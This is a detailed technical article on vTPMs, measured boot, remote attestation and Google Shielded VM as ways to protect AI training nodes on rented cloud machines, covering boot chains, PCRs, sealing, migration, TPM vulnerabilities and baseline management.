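# Virtual TPMs and shielded virtual machines for AI training on rented cloud instances

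## Secure Boot, measured boot and attestation: the background

Secure Boot, measured boot and remote attestation are ways to control, or to prove, what software a computer starts. Under Secure Boot, the firmware refuses to run boot software that lacks an accepted signature. Under measured boot, each stage records a hash of the next one, called a measurement, in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) before running it. The TPM stores these measurements, protects keys and signs statements about both. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere obtain a signed copy of the measurements and compare them with the expected ones. Engineers designed these methods for physical computers with a TPM chip on the motherboard, but cloud companies now offer them on rented virtual machines, where the TPM is software (a vTPM).

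When a company trains an AI model on rented machines, those machines hold the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the training data, and the keys to the company's storage. A large run can use hundreds of machines that no one at the company has ever seen, so the company wants evidence of what each one booted.

The provider is the company that owns and runs the cloud, and the tenant is the customer, here the organisation that trains the model. A host is a physical server that runs the provider's software, and a guest is a tenant's virtual machine on that server. The hypervisor is the host software that creates guests, gives them memory and devices, and keeps them apart. An instance is one rented machine.

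The evidence's usefulness depends on whom the tenant worries about. The tenant's own administrators can change a boot image, by accident or on purpose. Other tenants may run guests on the same host and try to break out of them. One of the provider's employees may misuse access to hosts. The provider itself writes the hypervisor and the guest's firmware, and it could alter either one under a court order, or unknowingly after an intruder gets into its build systems. Evidence that exposes a careless administrator may be of little use against the provider, because the provider's software produces it.

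### The boot chain

A server starts in stages, and each stage loads the next. On a typical Linux instance the order is:

1. The UEFI firmware (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface, the successor to the PC BIOS) sets up memory and devices and looks for something to boot.
2. It loads shim, a small program that carries the Linux distributor's own signing key. Microsoft signs shim, and most firmware already accepts Microsoft's key.
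3. Shim loads the boot loader, usually GRUB, which picks a kernel and a command line of options for it.
4. GRUB loads the kernel and an initial RAM disk, a temporary file system with the tools to find the real one.
5. The kernel loads its drivers, many of them as separate module files. On a training node the GPU driver is one of these.

Some images shorten the boot chain by packing the kernel, RAM disk and command line into one file that the firmware can start directly. Either way, whoever controls one stage controls everything after it, so the checks have to start with the first stage.

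Secure Boot checks signatures along this chain. According to Google Cloud's *Shielded VM overview*, on each boot the firmware compares each component's signature with a store of approved keys and does not run any component whose signature is missing or invalid. Shim and GRUB continue the check with the distributor's keys. Whether the kernel then requires its driver modules to be signed depends on how the distributor or the tenant configured it.

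A valid signature shows who approved a component, but not whether it is the version the tenant wanted. An old signed kernel with a known vulnerability will boot until someone revokes it. Secure Boot also gives a remote observer no way to tell whether an administrator has switched it off.

Unlike Secure Boot, measured boot doesn't block any software from running. If someone installs a malicious boot loader, the previous stage records its hash in the TPM and then runs the loader. After that, the loader can do anything except remove its hash.

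### Registers and the extend rule

A TPM stores hashes in a small set of Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), typically 24, each the size of one hash. No command writes a chosen value into a boot register. Osborn and Challener (2013) explain that software can only extend a PCR, which means that it sends the register's number and a digest (the hash of the component), and the TPM hashes the old value together with that digest.

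```
PCR_new = H(PCR_old || digest)
```

Here H is the hash function and || means concatenation. The registers that record the boot usually start at zero, and only a machine reset returns them to their starting value.

Take a loader with digest L and a kernel with digest K, both extended into one register:

```
after the loader:  P1 = H(0 || L)
after the kernel:  P2 = H(P1 || K)
```

If the kernel is different, with digest K′, the register ends at H(P1 || K′) instead of P2. If only the loader is different, P1 changes, and so does the final value. Measuring the same two components in the opposite order also gives a different value, H(H(0 || K) || L).

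This is easy to check with small numbers, using the toy rule new = (10 × old + digest) mod 97 in place of H, with L = 12 and K = 35. The register goes from 0 to 12 to 58. A kernel with digest 36 would leave it at 59, and extending K before L would take it from 0 to 35 to 71. The toy rule also shows why H must be a cryptographic hash. A malicious loader with digest 40 leaves 40 in the register, but it can then calculate that extending the register with 46 will produce 58, the honest value. With SHA-256, the usual hash function today, nobody knows a practical way to find such a number.

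No hash function with a fixed output size is strictly one-to-one, although Osborn and Challener treat it that way. Security depends on nobody being able to find two inputs with the same hash. Researchers have found such a pair for SHA-1, the function in the older TPM 1.2. For that reason, Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay tell implementers to use TPM 2.0 and SHA-256 in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*.

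A final hash doesn't reveal what went into it, so each stage also adds its measurements to an event log, a list of components and their digests. The log sits in ordinary memory, where an attacker can edit it. Anyone checking the log can detect an edit by starting from zero, applying the extend rule to each entry and comparing the result with the register.

The Trusted Computing Group is the industry body that writes the TPM standards. The Trusted Computing Group's *PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) assigns PCRs 0 to 7 to the firmware and leaves 8 to 15 to the operating system. The UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry* lists what Linux components put in the latter. Four registers come up most often in what follows:

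- PCR 0 holds the core firmware code.
- PCR 4 holds the boot loader and other programs that the firmware started, including those from failed boot attempts.
- PCR 7 holds the Secure Boot policy: whether it was on, and which keys it accepted or refused.
- PCR 12 holds the kernel command line, on images that use the boot components of systemd (the program that manages services on most Linux systems).

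The kernel command line should have its own register because an unmodified kernel booted with `init=/bin/sh` opens a root shell instead of starting the normal system. GRUB records the command line in PCR 8 and the files it reads, including the kernel, in PCR 9. TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains* describes these measurements as the link that extends the chain from the firmware into the operating system. The registers used depend on the loader, so a tenant has to know which loader its image uses before choosing which registers to check. Clouds also differ in what they record in PCR 0.

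PCR 4 identifies exact binaries, so it changes with every update to the loader. PCR 7 identifies the accepted signing keys, so it stays the same when the loader is updated, but also when it is downgraded. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* states that a tenant that checks PCR 7 must therefore issue a new certificate to shut out its own old images.

The code that takes the first measurement in the chain is itself unmeasured, because no earlier code exists to check it. The Trusted Computing Group calls this code the root of trust for measurement, and its specification simply assumes that the code is trustworthy. Fedorkow and colleagues point out that the TPM cannot verify it. The manufacturer supplies this code on a physical server, whereas the cloud provider supplies it on a virtual machine.

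Code that runs early can also record false events later. The Trusted Computing Group therefore warns against ignoring log entries for boot attempts that apparently failed, because malicious code may have run during one of them and then added events that falsely indicate it never started.

### The attestation exchange

The tenant cannot rely on PCR values reported only by the guest's own software, because a compromised guest can report anything. The TPM therefore signs the values itself, producing a signed statement called a quote.

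The endorsement key identifies the TPM, and the TPM's maker normally issues a certificate for it. This key is usually a decryption key, so a separate attestation key signs quotes. The TPM generates the attestation key internally, restricts it to signing statements that the TPM has composed, and never releases the private half, so software cannot get a forged quote signed.

Someone still has to establish that the attestation key is in the TPM that the endorsement key identifies. Commonly, a certificate authority does this by encrypting a random secret so that only a TPM holding both keys can recover it. The authority certifies the attestation key if the TPM returns the secret. Fedorkow and colleagues have the manufacturer establish the link before the device ships. Each device leaves the factory with an identity key (in place of the endorsement key) and an attestation key, and the certificates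 for both carry the same serial number and are signed by the same manufacturer.

Without such a link, a compromised machine can forward the tenant's request to a clean machine and return that machine's genuine quote. A training cluster has many suitable clean machines because hundreds of its nodes boot the same image.

The service that checks the evidence is the verifier, and it should run somewhere other than on the machine under examination. Fedorkow and colleagues wrote their procedure for routers, switches and firewalls and left virtual machines out of scope, but the steps carry over:

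1. The verifier obtains reference measurements, the values it expects from a known good image. A software vendor can publish them in signed form, and a tenant that builds its own images can calculate them.
2. The instance boots, and each stage extends the next one's hash into the TPM and adds it to the event log.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and names the PCRs it wants.
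4. The TPM packages the PCR values with the nonce and signs the package with the attestation key.
5. Software on the instance returns this quote together with the event log and the attestation key's certificate. The verifier need not trust that software, because any change to the quote breaks the signature.
6. The verifier checks that the certificate leads back to an authority it accepts, that the signature is valid and that the nonce is the one it sent. A wrong nonce suggests that someone is replaying an old quote.
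7. The verifier recomputes the PCR values from the log and compares them with the quote. Then it compares the log entries it cares about with the reference measurements.
8. It decides. A node that passes might receive its storage keys and join the cluster, while one that fails gets neither.

If a PCR equals a known good value, the verifier can skip the log for that register. This works for firmware, loader and kernel, which run once in a fixed order. Once the operating system is running, programs start in an unpredictable order, so the PCR may have no single correct value and the verifier has to check each log entry.

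Attestation compares a machine's measurements with a list of reference values, and that list can be wrong. If an intruder plants a back door in the tenant's build system before that system hashes the image, the reference values will include the back door and every node will pass. An altered instance will also pass if the tenant copied the reference values from its first boot and someone had already altered it by then.

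### Sealing

Sealing uses the PCRs without any verifier. A program gives the TPM a secret, often a disk encryption key, and a set of PCR values. The TPM encrypts the secret and decrypts it only while its current PCRs match that set. If someone boots the instance with a different kernel, the values differ and the disk stays locked.

Unsealing does not use the event log, as the Trusted Computing Group notes, and it either succeeds or fails. That makes sealing simple but rather brittle. A verifier reading the log can recognize a new but legitimate kernel and accept it, whereas a sealed key becomes unavailable after the same update unless the tenant has already resealed it to the new PCR values. The UAPI Group describes a looser policy, under which the TPM accepts any PCR state that a particular key has signed. This makes updates easy, but the secret is only as safe as that signing key.

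A policy can also depend on how far the boot has progressed. Before the firmware starts the boot loader, it extends a separator into PCRs 0 to 7. If the firmware seals a secret to a PCR's value from just before the separator, it can unseal that secret early in the next boot. After the firmware extends the separator, the PCR cannot return to the earlier value until the machine resets, so the operating system cannot unseal the secret.

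With sealing, the TPM on the rented machine controls the release of the key, under a policy that the tenant set earlier. With attestation, the tenant can keep the key on its own verifier, send it only after receiving a valid quote, and stop sending it as soon as someone finds a vulnerability in the instance's kernel. Either way, the key ends up in the running instance's memory, and anyone who controls the instance from then on can copy it.

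### After the boot

Fedorkow and colleagues write that the goal of attestation is to provide assurance that software was "authentic and unmodified when the device started". They leave continuous checks of a running system to other researchers.

Suppose a node boots the right image at nine in the morning, and at noon an attacker exploits a flaw in a network service and takes over the kernel. No boot component has changed and nobody has rebooted the machine, so PCRs 0, 4, 7 and 12 still hold their nine o'clock values. A verifier that requests a quote at one o'clock receives its own fresh nonce, a valid signature and all the expected values. The nonce proves that the quote is new, but the attack goes undetected because the measurements were taken at boot, four hours earlier.

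Linux can partly close this gap with its Integrity Measurement Architecture, which hashes files selected by a policy as the system runs or opens them, and extends the hashes into PCR 10. A verifier could then detect a tampered program launched after boot, but not an exploit that altered a process already in memory.

Even the firmware measurements can become outdated. The Trusted Computing Group notes that some components recorded in PCRs 2 and 3, such as the firmware of add-in cards, can be updated while the operating system runs, and the registers keep the old measurements until the next boot. Training scripts, datasets and checkpoints that a node downloads after booting don't enter the boot record unless the tenant arranges to measure them separately. The same limits apply to a TPM chip in a server that the company owns and keeps in its own building.

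## How a hypervisor gives each virtual machine its own TPM

A server normally has one TPM chip, with one set of PCRs and one endorsement key, but a host may run dozens of guests. If they all shared the chip, their boot measurements would end up in the same registers and a verifier could not tell which guest had booted what. Berger, Cáceres and colleagues at IBM avoided this in *vTPM* (2006) by writing the whole TPM in software and running a separate copy for each guest. They built their prototype on Xen, an open-source hypervisor, and ran into problems that cloud vTPMs still have.

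### The path of a command

Xen has one privileged guest, the management VM, which starts the other guests and handles devices for them. In the prototype, a program called the vTPM manager runs there. It creates and deletes vTPMs, each a complete TPM with its own registers and keys, and passes every guest's commands to the right one. The TPM driver has two halves, one in the guest and one in the management VM. When a program in the guest wants a quote, the following happens:

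1. The program sends the command to the guest's ordinary TPM device, just as it would with a chip.
2. The guest's half of the driver copies the command into a page of memory that the management VM can also read, and raises an interrupt there.
3. The other half of the driver reads the command. Each guest has its own interrupt number, which shows where the command came from.
4. That half of the driver puts a 4-byte number in front of the command to identify the guest's vTPM.
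5. The vTPM carries out the command in software, signs the quote with its own attestation key, and sends the response back the same way.

A TPM command doesn't identify its sender, so routing depends on a 4-byte number that the management VM adds after the command leaves the guest. A guest therefore can't forge the number to reach another guest's vTPM. The management VM also keeps a list of which vTPM belongs to which guest, because a guest that restarts needs the same vTPM to unseal its disk key, and no other vTPM can do so.

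These measures protect guests from one another but not from the management VM, which holds the list and runs the vTPMs as ordinary processes. Whoever controls the management VM can read the vTPMs' private keys and so could forge a quote.

### Why the binding is loose

A PC maker solders the TPM to the motherboard, and the endorsement key's certificate confirms that the TPM is a real chip attached to a particular kind of machine. Berger and colleagues describe a vTPM's binding to its platform as loose and subject to change. It is loose because only software connects the two, through a process running on the host and an entry in a list. It can change because an operator can suspend a guest on one host and resume it on another, which may run a different hypervisor version.

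A verifier needs to know what software runs beneath the guest, because the hypervisor can read and alter everything in the guest. A quote that covers only the guest's kernel gives no information about that software.

In the prototype, the host therefore measured the hypervisor and the management VM's kernel and RAM disk into its physical TPM at startup. Each vTPM showed the physical TPM's values in its lower registers (PCRs 0 to 8, for example) and the guest's own measurements in the upper ones. Guests could read the lower registers but not extend them. A verifier that did not trust the values from the vTPM could also challenge the physical TPM directly.

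This layout would not suit a current cloud instance, because the instance's own virtual UEFI firmware needs PCRs 0 to 7. The prototype's guests had no firmware to measure their boot, so a setup command extended measurements of their kernel and RAM disk into the vTPM. Even if the vTPM had spare registers, a tenant would need reference measurements for the provider's hypervisor to use the host's values.

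### Who certifies the keys

Each vTPM in the prototype generates its own endorsement key, unrelated to the chip's. Software generates keys faster than a chip does, and a vTPM with independent keys is easier to move. But no chip manufacturer has certified the new key, so someone else has to. Berger and colleagues give four options:

- The physical TPM can vouch for the vTPM's endorsement key. It signs a quote that contains a hash of the key's certificate where the nonce would normally go, which ties the certificate to the host and its PCR values. A certificate authority then certifies the vTPM's attestation key in the usual way.
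- The physical TPM's attestation key can certify the vTPM's attestation key directly. This is quick and needs no authority for each guest, but the guest's software has to follow a non-standard procedure.
- A local authority, such as the organisation that runs the hosts, can issue the endorsement certificate.
- A secure coprocessor can replace the TPM chip and run the vTPMs itself. This is a plug-in card that reacts to physical tampering, and its maker certifies it. Any of the other arrangements can then start from the card's certificate. In 2006 such a card cost over $1,000, against about $1 for a TPM chip.

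The authors compared the three options that don't need special hardware:

| Who certifies what | Link to the host | Guest software follows the normal procedure | What a move to another host invalidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical TPM certifies the vTPM's endorsement key | Yes | Yes | Endorsement key and attestation keys |
| Physical TPM certifies the vTPM's attestation key | Yes | No | Attestation keys |
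| Local authority certifies the vTPM's endorsement key | No | Yes | Nothing |

A certificate that identifies the host becomes false when the guest moves to another host. Programs inside the guest then have to know about the move so that they can replace their keys and certificates. A client might also check the certificate during the move and go on trusting it afterwards. The paper suggested notifying interested parties of each move, but no such service was built. It also proposed that a verifier should be able to see a history of the hosts a guest had run on, but an efficient way to provide one had not yet been found. A local authority avoids this work only because its certificate never identified the host.

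The large clouds follow the general design. According to *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023), the host's virtualization software emulates the vTPMs of Google, Azure, AWS and Alibaba, so the tenant has to trust the provider. The paper proposes instead running the vTPM in memory that the host cannot read. For certification, Google, Microsoft and AWS come closest to the local authority. Each confirms through its own certificates or API that a key belongs to a particular instance, and the tenant has to trust the provider about what runs beneath the instance.

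### Moving a vTPM to another host

Moving a guest without its vTPM would cut it off from its sealed secrets and lose the record of its boot. Starting again with an empty vTPM would not help, because some of the software that ran earlier may no longer be there to measure. The vTPM's state therefore has to travel with the guest, and the transfer must not leave two working copies behind. The protocol of Berger and colleagues works as follows:

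1. The destination creates an empty vTPM, which generates a nonce.
2. The source vTPM locks itself to that nonce, and the guest can no longer change its state.
3. The source encrypts the state with a new symmetric key and exports it piece by piece. The state includes keys, counters and the contents of the TPM's permanent memory. Each piece becomes inaccessible at the source once it has left, and the source adds its hash to a running digest.
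4. The source host's root vTPM, which created the guest's vTPM, transfers the storage key that protects the symmetric key to its counterpart at the destination.
5. The destination checks the nonce, decrypts the state and recalculates the digest. The vTPM resumes only if the digests match.

The nonce ties the export to one destination, and the digest makes it possible to detect any piece that someone altered or omitted in transit. In a live migration, where the guest keeps running until the last moment, the extra downtime is at most the time needed to finish the current TPM command, transfer the state and rebuild it.

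This works only if the source and destination both run unmodified vTPM software. A modified source could keep its state after exporting it, and a modified destination could ignore the nonce. The paper explicitly assumes a trustworthy destination, and suggests that the source request a certificate for the destination's storage key before sending anything.

### State that the host stores

A TPM chip keeps its permanent state inside its own package, so an administrator with only software access to the host can't copy its private keys to a file or set its counters back. A vTPM's state has to survive a power-off, so it is kept as an ordinary file on the host's storage. But Berger and colleagues credit only the coprocessor card with protection against hardware tampering, not an ordinary TPM chip or a vTPM.

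The prototype encrypts that file, for example with a key sealed to the boot measurements in the host's physical TPM. Someone who steals the disk, or boots the host with a different hypervisor, can't decrypt the file. But the host's normal software must be able to decrypt it to start the guest.

Encryption also doesn't prevent copying. If an operator duplicates a guest's disk and its encrypted vTPM file, then starts both copies on hosts that can decrypt the file, the two guests will have the same endorsement key and sealed secrets. A verifier that identifies training nodes by their endorsement keys would treat them as one node.

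Rollback, which means restoring an earlier snapshot of a vTPM's state, can also undo the TPM's counters. TPMs can count wrong password guesses and lock out further attempts after a set number. If the limit is 10, an attacker guessing a four-digit PIN on a physical chip can try only 10 of the 10,000 possible PINs before the lockout. An attacker who can restore vTPM snapshots could reset the count after every 10 tries and cover every PIN in at most 1,000 rounds. Similarly, a tenant may use a TPM counter to record the oldest image version it still accepts. Restoring last month's vTPM file also restores last month's counter, so an image the tenant has since withdrawn becomes acceptable again.

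The old file decrypts correctly and passes any integrity check because it was once the genuine state. To detect a rollback, the host would have to tie each saved version to a value that cannot decrease, such as a counter in its physical TPM. The migration nonce does not help detect rollbacks because it controls transfers between hosts, not saved copies.

Snapshots can also leave a vTPM's state mismatched with its guest's. The prototype's scripts reset the vTPM when a guest boots and restore its state when a suspended guest resumes. If they restored the old registers at a fresh boot, a quote would describe the previous boot. A snapshot of a running guest therefore has to save the guest's memory and vTPM state at the same moment, and the host has to restore them together.

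Restoring a vTPM's saved state can cause failures even on an honest host. OSV's *CVE-2026-85769* (2026), a September entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in libtpms, a library that supplies the vTPM for many Linux hosts. The library did not properly check a length field while restoring the state, so a malformed file could crash the vTPM and take down the guest that depended on it. Nobody has confirmed any leak or corruption of data from this flaw.

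### Flaws in vTPM code

A guest can send its vTPM any sequence of bytes, and the vTPM processes them on the host. A flaw in the vTPM's code can therefore let a guest break into the host, where other tenants' guests may be running, whereas the same flaw in a TPM chip would expose only the chip.

Many vTPMs also share code. The Trusted Computing Group publishes a reference implementation of TPM 2.0 along with the standard, and both chip makers and hypervisor developers build on it, so a mistake in it can spread to many products. *Vulnerabilities in the TPM 2.0 reference implementation code*, from the security company Quarkslab, describes two errors in how the code handled encrypted command parameters. One (CVE-2023-1018) let a guest make the vTPM read two bytes beyond the end of a command, and the other (CVE-2023-1017) let it write two bytes beyond the end. An ordinary program in the guest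 could trigger either error. Quarkslab confirmed the flaws in Microsoft's Hyper-V, VMware Workstation, libtpms and at least one physical chip, which stopped responding until someone restarted the computer.

CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, warned in *TCG TPM2.0 implementations vulnerable to memory corruption* (2023) that an attacker might read or overwrite protected data such as keys, or run code inside the TPM, where the rest of the machine might not detect it. It advised high-security users to consider remote attestation to detect changes. Attestation is weak against the worst outcome, an attacker running code inside the TPM, because that attacker may also control the quotes attestation relies on.

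It was less clear how much damage an attacker could do by writing two bytes on a cloud server. Google had said that the core of its vTPM came from IBM's version of the reference code, and Quarkslab found the errors in that version. For Azure, Quarkslab had tested only the Hyper-V vTPM in Windows 10, and it had little information about AWS or Oracle. Microsoft patched Hyper-V in March 2023 but rated the impact of the write error on standard Azure servers as low, because its engineers had found no consistent, easy way to gain privileges or run code with two bytes. Quarkslab was more concerned, because its researchers had previously taken over a Google security chip with an error that wrote a single byte, and the outcome depended on what each vTPM stored next to its command buffer. It said an attacker might be able to escape to the host but did not demonstrate this.

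In 2025, a missing consistency check in the reference code's signing function (CVE-2025-2884) again allowed reads beyond the intended data. CERT/CC warned that this could expose sensitive data from TPM memory. The effect on libtpms was milder because the library detected the bad read and stopped. According to SUSE, this left the guest without its vTPM. *VSA-2025-004* (2025), from Vates, the company behind the XCP-ng hypervisor, rated the flaw low because a guest could crash only its own vTPM. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-24896* lists the vTPM of Google's Shielded VMs among the affected products, but it is a database entry and so only second-hand evidence.

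Two versions of libtpms had a different kind of defect. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-21444* (2026) explains that they returned the wrong initialization vector, a value that later encryption steps depend on, which weakened the encryption of the guest's data. An attacker could benefit from this without breaking into the host.

The most serious flaw for attestation became public in August 2026. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) reports that every version of the reference code up to 2025 could treat a key from outside the TPM as one the TPM held, because the code reused memory without erasing it (CVE-2026-6726). An attacker with administrator rights on the machine could obtain a certificate for their own attestation key and then sign any PCR values. Malware that loads while a training node boots could use this flaw to forge a quote showing a clean boot.

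A companion flaw (CVE-2026-6727) let an attacker work out secrets encrypted to the endorsement key by timing their decryption. Those secrets include the challenge that ties an attestation key to its TPM.

CERT/CC's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) lists the TPMs of AMD and Intel as affected by both flaws. An earlier fix had already protected libtpms from the key confusion, and only unusual builds of it had the timing flaw. The notice lists AWS, Google and Microsoft as "Unknown", which means only that they had given CERT/CC no statement by 12 August. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) rated the key confusion high severity and said customers did not need to do anything because Google would update their systems during planned maintenance.

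Tenants can't patch a vTPM, but those that run their own certificate authority can stop accepting forged keys before the provider's update arrives. The Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) recommends replacing the usual challenge with an exchange in which the TPM returns an authenticated description of the attestation key, and rejecting any key that the description shows to be external. For the timing flaw, it suggests setting a deadline to limit how many decryptions an attacker can complete. The attack needs roughly one decryption for each of the 2,048 bits in a padded message. If each decryption takes 100 milliseconds, an attacker can complete only about 1,000 in 100 seconds, less than half the number needed. The guidance also recommends checking TPMs repeatedly rather than once after the update, because some will accept older, vulnerable firmware again.

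## Google Shielded VM

Shielded VM is a set of options for Google's virtual machines: Secure Boot, a vTPM with measured boot, and integrity monitoring, which compares each boot with an earlier one and reports the result to the tenant. In *Virtual Trusted Platform Module for Shielded VMs* (2018), Zimmerman announced that Google had attached vTPMs to several of its standard images. SecurityWeek's *Google Hardens Cloud Workloads With Shielded VMs* listed the threats Google had in mind as malicious insiders at the tenant, malicious guest firmware, and attacks through flaws in the guest's kernel or programs, and did not include Google itself.

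### From creation to the first boot

When a tenant creates a training node from its own Linux image, the vTPM and integrity monitoring are on by default. Secure Boot is off by default, according to *How to enable Secure Boot for your AI workloads* (Strzelczyk and Eidelman, 2025), although SecurityWeek reported that every option was on by default in the 2018 beta.

The node boots with UEFI firmware that Google builds. Google Cloud states that Google signs this firmware through an internal certificate authority and verifies the signature whether or not Secure Boot is on. The tenant takes no part in this check.

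If the tenant has turned on Secure Boot, the firmware next checks the boot loader's signature against a list of approved certificates called db. A change to db needs a signature from a key exchange key (KEK), and a change to the KEKs needs one from the platform key. By default, db contains Microsoft's certificates and the platform key is Google's, so Google has to sign the KEK updates that it distributes (Google Cloud, *Update KEK and db certificates*). A tenant can build an image with its own keys instead.

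When a signature check fails, the node's serial console shows `UEFI: Failed to load image` and `Security Violation`. GPU drivers often fail a later signature check because most Linux distributions don't include signed copies of them.

During boot, the firmware and loader extend their measurements into the vTPM. Google built the vTPM with BoringSSL, its own cryptographic library, and ties each vTPM permanently to one instance. If the tenant restores a snapshot of the boot disk to another instance, that instance cannot unseal a disk key sealed in the first vTPM.

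### The integrity policy baseline

The PCR values measured during the node's first boot become its integrity policy baseline, and Google compares every later boot with them. For each boot, Google reports an early result, which covers the firmware from its start until it hands over to the boot loader, and a late result, which covers the boot loader and the kernel. Both appear in Cloud Monitoring, where the tenant can set an alert for failures. Cloud Logging records the PCR values behind these results, with a boot counter to identify entries from the same boot.

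Google does not independently know what the tenant's image should contain. Google Cloud writes that the first baseline comes from the "implicitly trusted boot image". Suppose an intruder has replaced the boot loader in that image and Secure Boot is off. The first boot records the malicious loader in PCR 4, and that value becomes the baseline. Every later boot produces the same value and passes the integrity check. If an administrator then finds the malicious loader and reinstalls the legitimate one, the next boot fails the check.

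Google also compares each instance only with its own baseline, so two nodes in the same cluster could boot different kernels and both pass. A tenant that creates nodes for one training run and deletes them afterwards may boot each node only once, leaving no later boot to compare. For such a cluster, the logs are more useful than the pass or fail results. Nodes that boot the same image in the same way should have the same PCR 4 value, so the tenant can look for any node whose value differs.

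Shielded VM can detect changes between one boot and the next. It does not detect an attack on the running kernel, and a restart reveals the attack only if the attacker has altered something that the baseline covers. Strzelczyk and Eidelman call Shielded VM the only major cloud offering of its kind that can track changes "beyond initial boot" without separate tools, but this applies only to changes between boots.

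### What the Linux registers cover

On Linux, Google's logs typically contain four registers, and only two of them affect the result:

| PCR | Contents on a Google Linux instance | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Firmware version and type of memory encryption | No |
| 4 | Shim in the early report; also the second-stage loader and kernel in the late report | Yes |
| 5 | Partition table of the disk (late report only) | No |
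| 7 | Secure Boot policy | Yes |

The Trusted Computing Group's specification reserves PCR 0 for the firmware code, but Google extends only three events into it: the firmware's version, the memory-encryption technology and the closing separator. Two firmware builds with the same version label would therefore produce the same PCR 0 value, even if one contained a back door.

The value of PCR 0 doesn't change during the life of the instance. Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* explains that stable values prevent a firmware update from causing a verifier to reject a legitimate workload. According to the same page, Google upgrades the firmware when an instance resets, but PCR 0 stays the same. PCR 0 can therefore record an older version than the one running.

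PCR 4 appears in both reports because the boot process extends it several times. After a kernel update, the early result passes because shim has not changed, but the late result fails. A new shim makes both results fail. Switching Secure Boot off changes PCR 7, which both stages compare.

The PCRs that Google lists for integrity monitoring on Linux don't include PCR 8 or PCR 9, where GRUB records the kernel command line and the files it reads. If an intruder edits GRUB's configuration to add `init=/bin/sh`, PCR 8 changes but PCRs 4 and 7 don't. Integrity monitoring based on the listed PCRs would therefore not detect the edit, nor would it detect an altered initial RAM disk. Google says the lists vary with the operating system and its configuration, so a tenant would need to test its own image to confirm this.

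It is also unclear how far integrity monitoring covers drivers on Linux. Google Cloud warns that installing a kernel driver will cause a failure. This fits Windows, where PCR 13 records the boot drivers and counts towards the late result, but the Linux lists include no register for drivers.

### Updates and baseline resets

After a kernel update, the tenant has to reset the baseline or every later boot will fail. The order of events in the log is:

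1. The node boots the new kernel. The early result passes and the late result fails.
2. Someone runs `gcloud compute instances update` with the option `--shielded-learn-integrity-policy`. The instance has to be running at the time.
3. Google copies the latest boot's measurements into the baseline and logs the change as `setShieldedInstanceIntegrityPolicy`.
4. Google compares the same boot with the new baseline, and both results pass.

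The reset request contains no PCR values and makes Google accept whatever the node last booted. An administrator who expects a failure after an update may therefore accept a malicious loader along with the new kernel.

Anyone with the permission `compute.instances.setShieldedInstanceIntegrityPolicy` can reset the baseline. Google's standard Compute Instance Admin and Compute Security Admin roles both include it, and both can also change the Shielded VM options. A dishonest administrator with either role could switch off Secure Boot, install a different kernel and reset the baseline. The main trace would then be the log entries for the Secure Boot change and the baseline reset, so the tenant should set alerts on these as well as on failures. The tenant can also create custom roles that withhold the reset permission from the people who manage the nodes.

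Malware with root access to the guest can't reset the baseline through the vTPM, because the reset goes through Google's API. It could reset the baseline through that API if the tenant had given the node's service account a role that permits it.

Google Cloud's *Automating responses to integrity validation failures* shows how to replace the administrator's judgment with a list of known good values. A program receives each integrity event from the logs. If the late boot report shows a failure, the program looks up the node's PCRs 0, 4 and 7 in the tenant's database. It resets the baseline if it finds a match and otherwise shuts the node down. To approve an update, the tenant first installs it on one node and copies that node's measurements into the database. The program waits for the late boot report because a reset replaces the whole baseline, so acting on a good early boot report could also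 accept a bad kernel.

The tutorial then demonstrates this on an Ubuntu instance with Secure Boot on. The user installs a generic kernel whose signature the instance doesn't accept, so the instance fails to boot. When the user turns Secure Boot off, the kernel starts, but PCR 4 and PCR 7 have changed, so the program shuts the instance down. The instance stays up only after the user adds the new values to the database.

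This arrangement has two weaknesses for a training cluster. The program receives the failure after the node has booted, and by then the node may already have opened its storage and joined the run. The lookup also includes PCR 0, which depends on the firmware version when Google created the instance. Nodes with identical images may therefore need different database entries if the tenant created some before a major firmware update and others after it.

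### Expired certificates and sealed disk keys

The Microsoft certificate that firmware uses to check shim expired on 27 June 2026. Google Cloud had begun giving new instances the 2023 replacement by 7 November 2025, but older instances lack it until someone adds it. They still boot, because the expiry alone doesn't make the firmware reject their existing shim. With Secure Boot on, however, they would reject a future shim signed only under the new certificate. Linux distributors plan to sign with both certificates for the foreseeable future, so Google doesn't expect this problem immediately.

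Adding the new certificate as a repair changes PCR 7, so a disk key sealed to the old value will no longer unseal. At the next boot, the node stops and waits for someone to type a passphrase. This can happen even with Secure Boot off, because PCR 7 records the certificate lists either way. Creating a new instance from a disk snapshot doesn't avoid the problem, since the new instance has a different vTPM.

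Google Cloud lists such boot failures as a known issue "in rare cases", but on a cluster, hundreds of unattended nodes could stop at the same prompt. To avoid this, the tenant first makes sure it has the recovery keys and unseals the disk key. It then installs the certificates before any new shim and reseals the disk key to the new PCR 7 value.

### How a tenant runs its own attestation

With integrity monitoring, Google compares the VM's boot measurements with a baseline, and the tenant reads the result. A tenant that wants to check the measurements itself needs a quote from the vTPM and a key to verify the quote.

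According to Google Cloud, the command `gcloud compute instances get-shielded-identity` returns the public halves of an encryption key and a signing key, and Google calls both endorsement keys. Deno's *ShieldedInstanceIdentity*, a generated copy of Google's API definition, uses the standard names, calling the encryption key the endorsement key and the signing key an attestation key. The tenant can therefore get a named instance's public attestation key from Google, without a separate certificate authority and its encrypted challenge.

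Google's *go-tpm-tools* (2026), an open-source library that is not an official Google product, provides the tools for the rest of the exchange. The tenant's verifier first requests the node's signing key from the API, which requires only the permission `compute.instances.getShieldedInstanceIdentity`. GitHub's *Snippet which uses GCE Compute API to retrieve the ekCert* shows how to give an outside verifier a role with that one permission. The node then runs `gotpm attest` with the verifier's nonce, and the verifier uses the key from the API to check the quote and event log in the usual way.

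The tenant chooses which registers to compare, so it can include PCRs 8 and 9. It can also calculate the expected values before installing an update, whereas Google's baseline can reflect a new kernel only after that kernel has booted.

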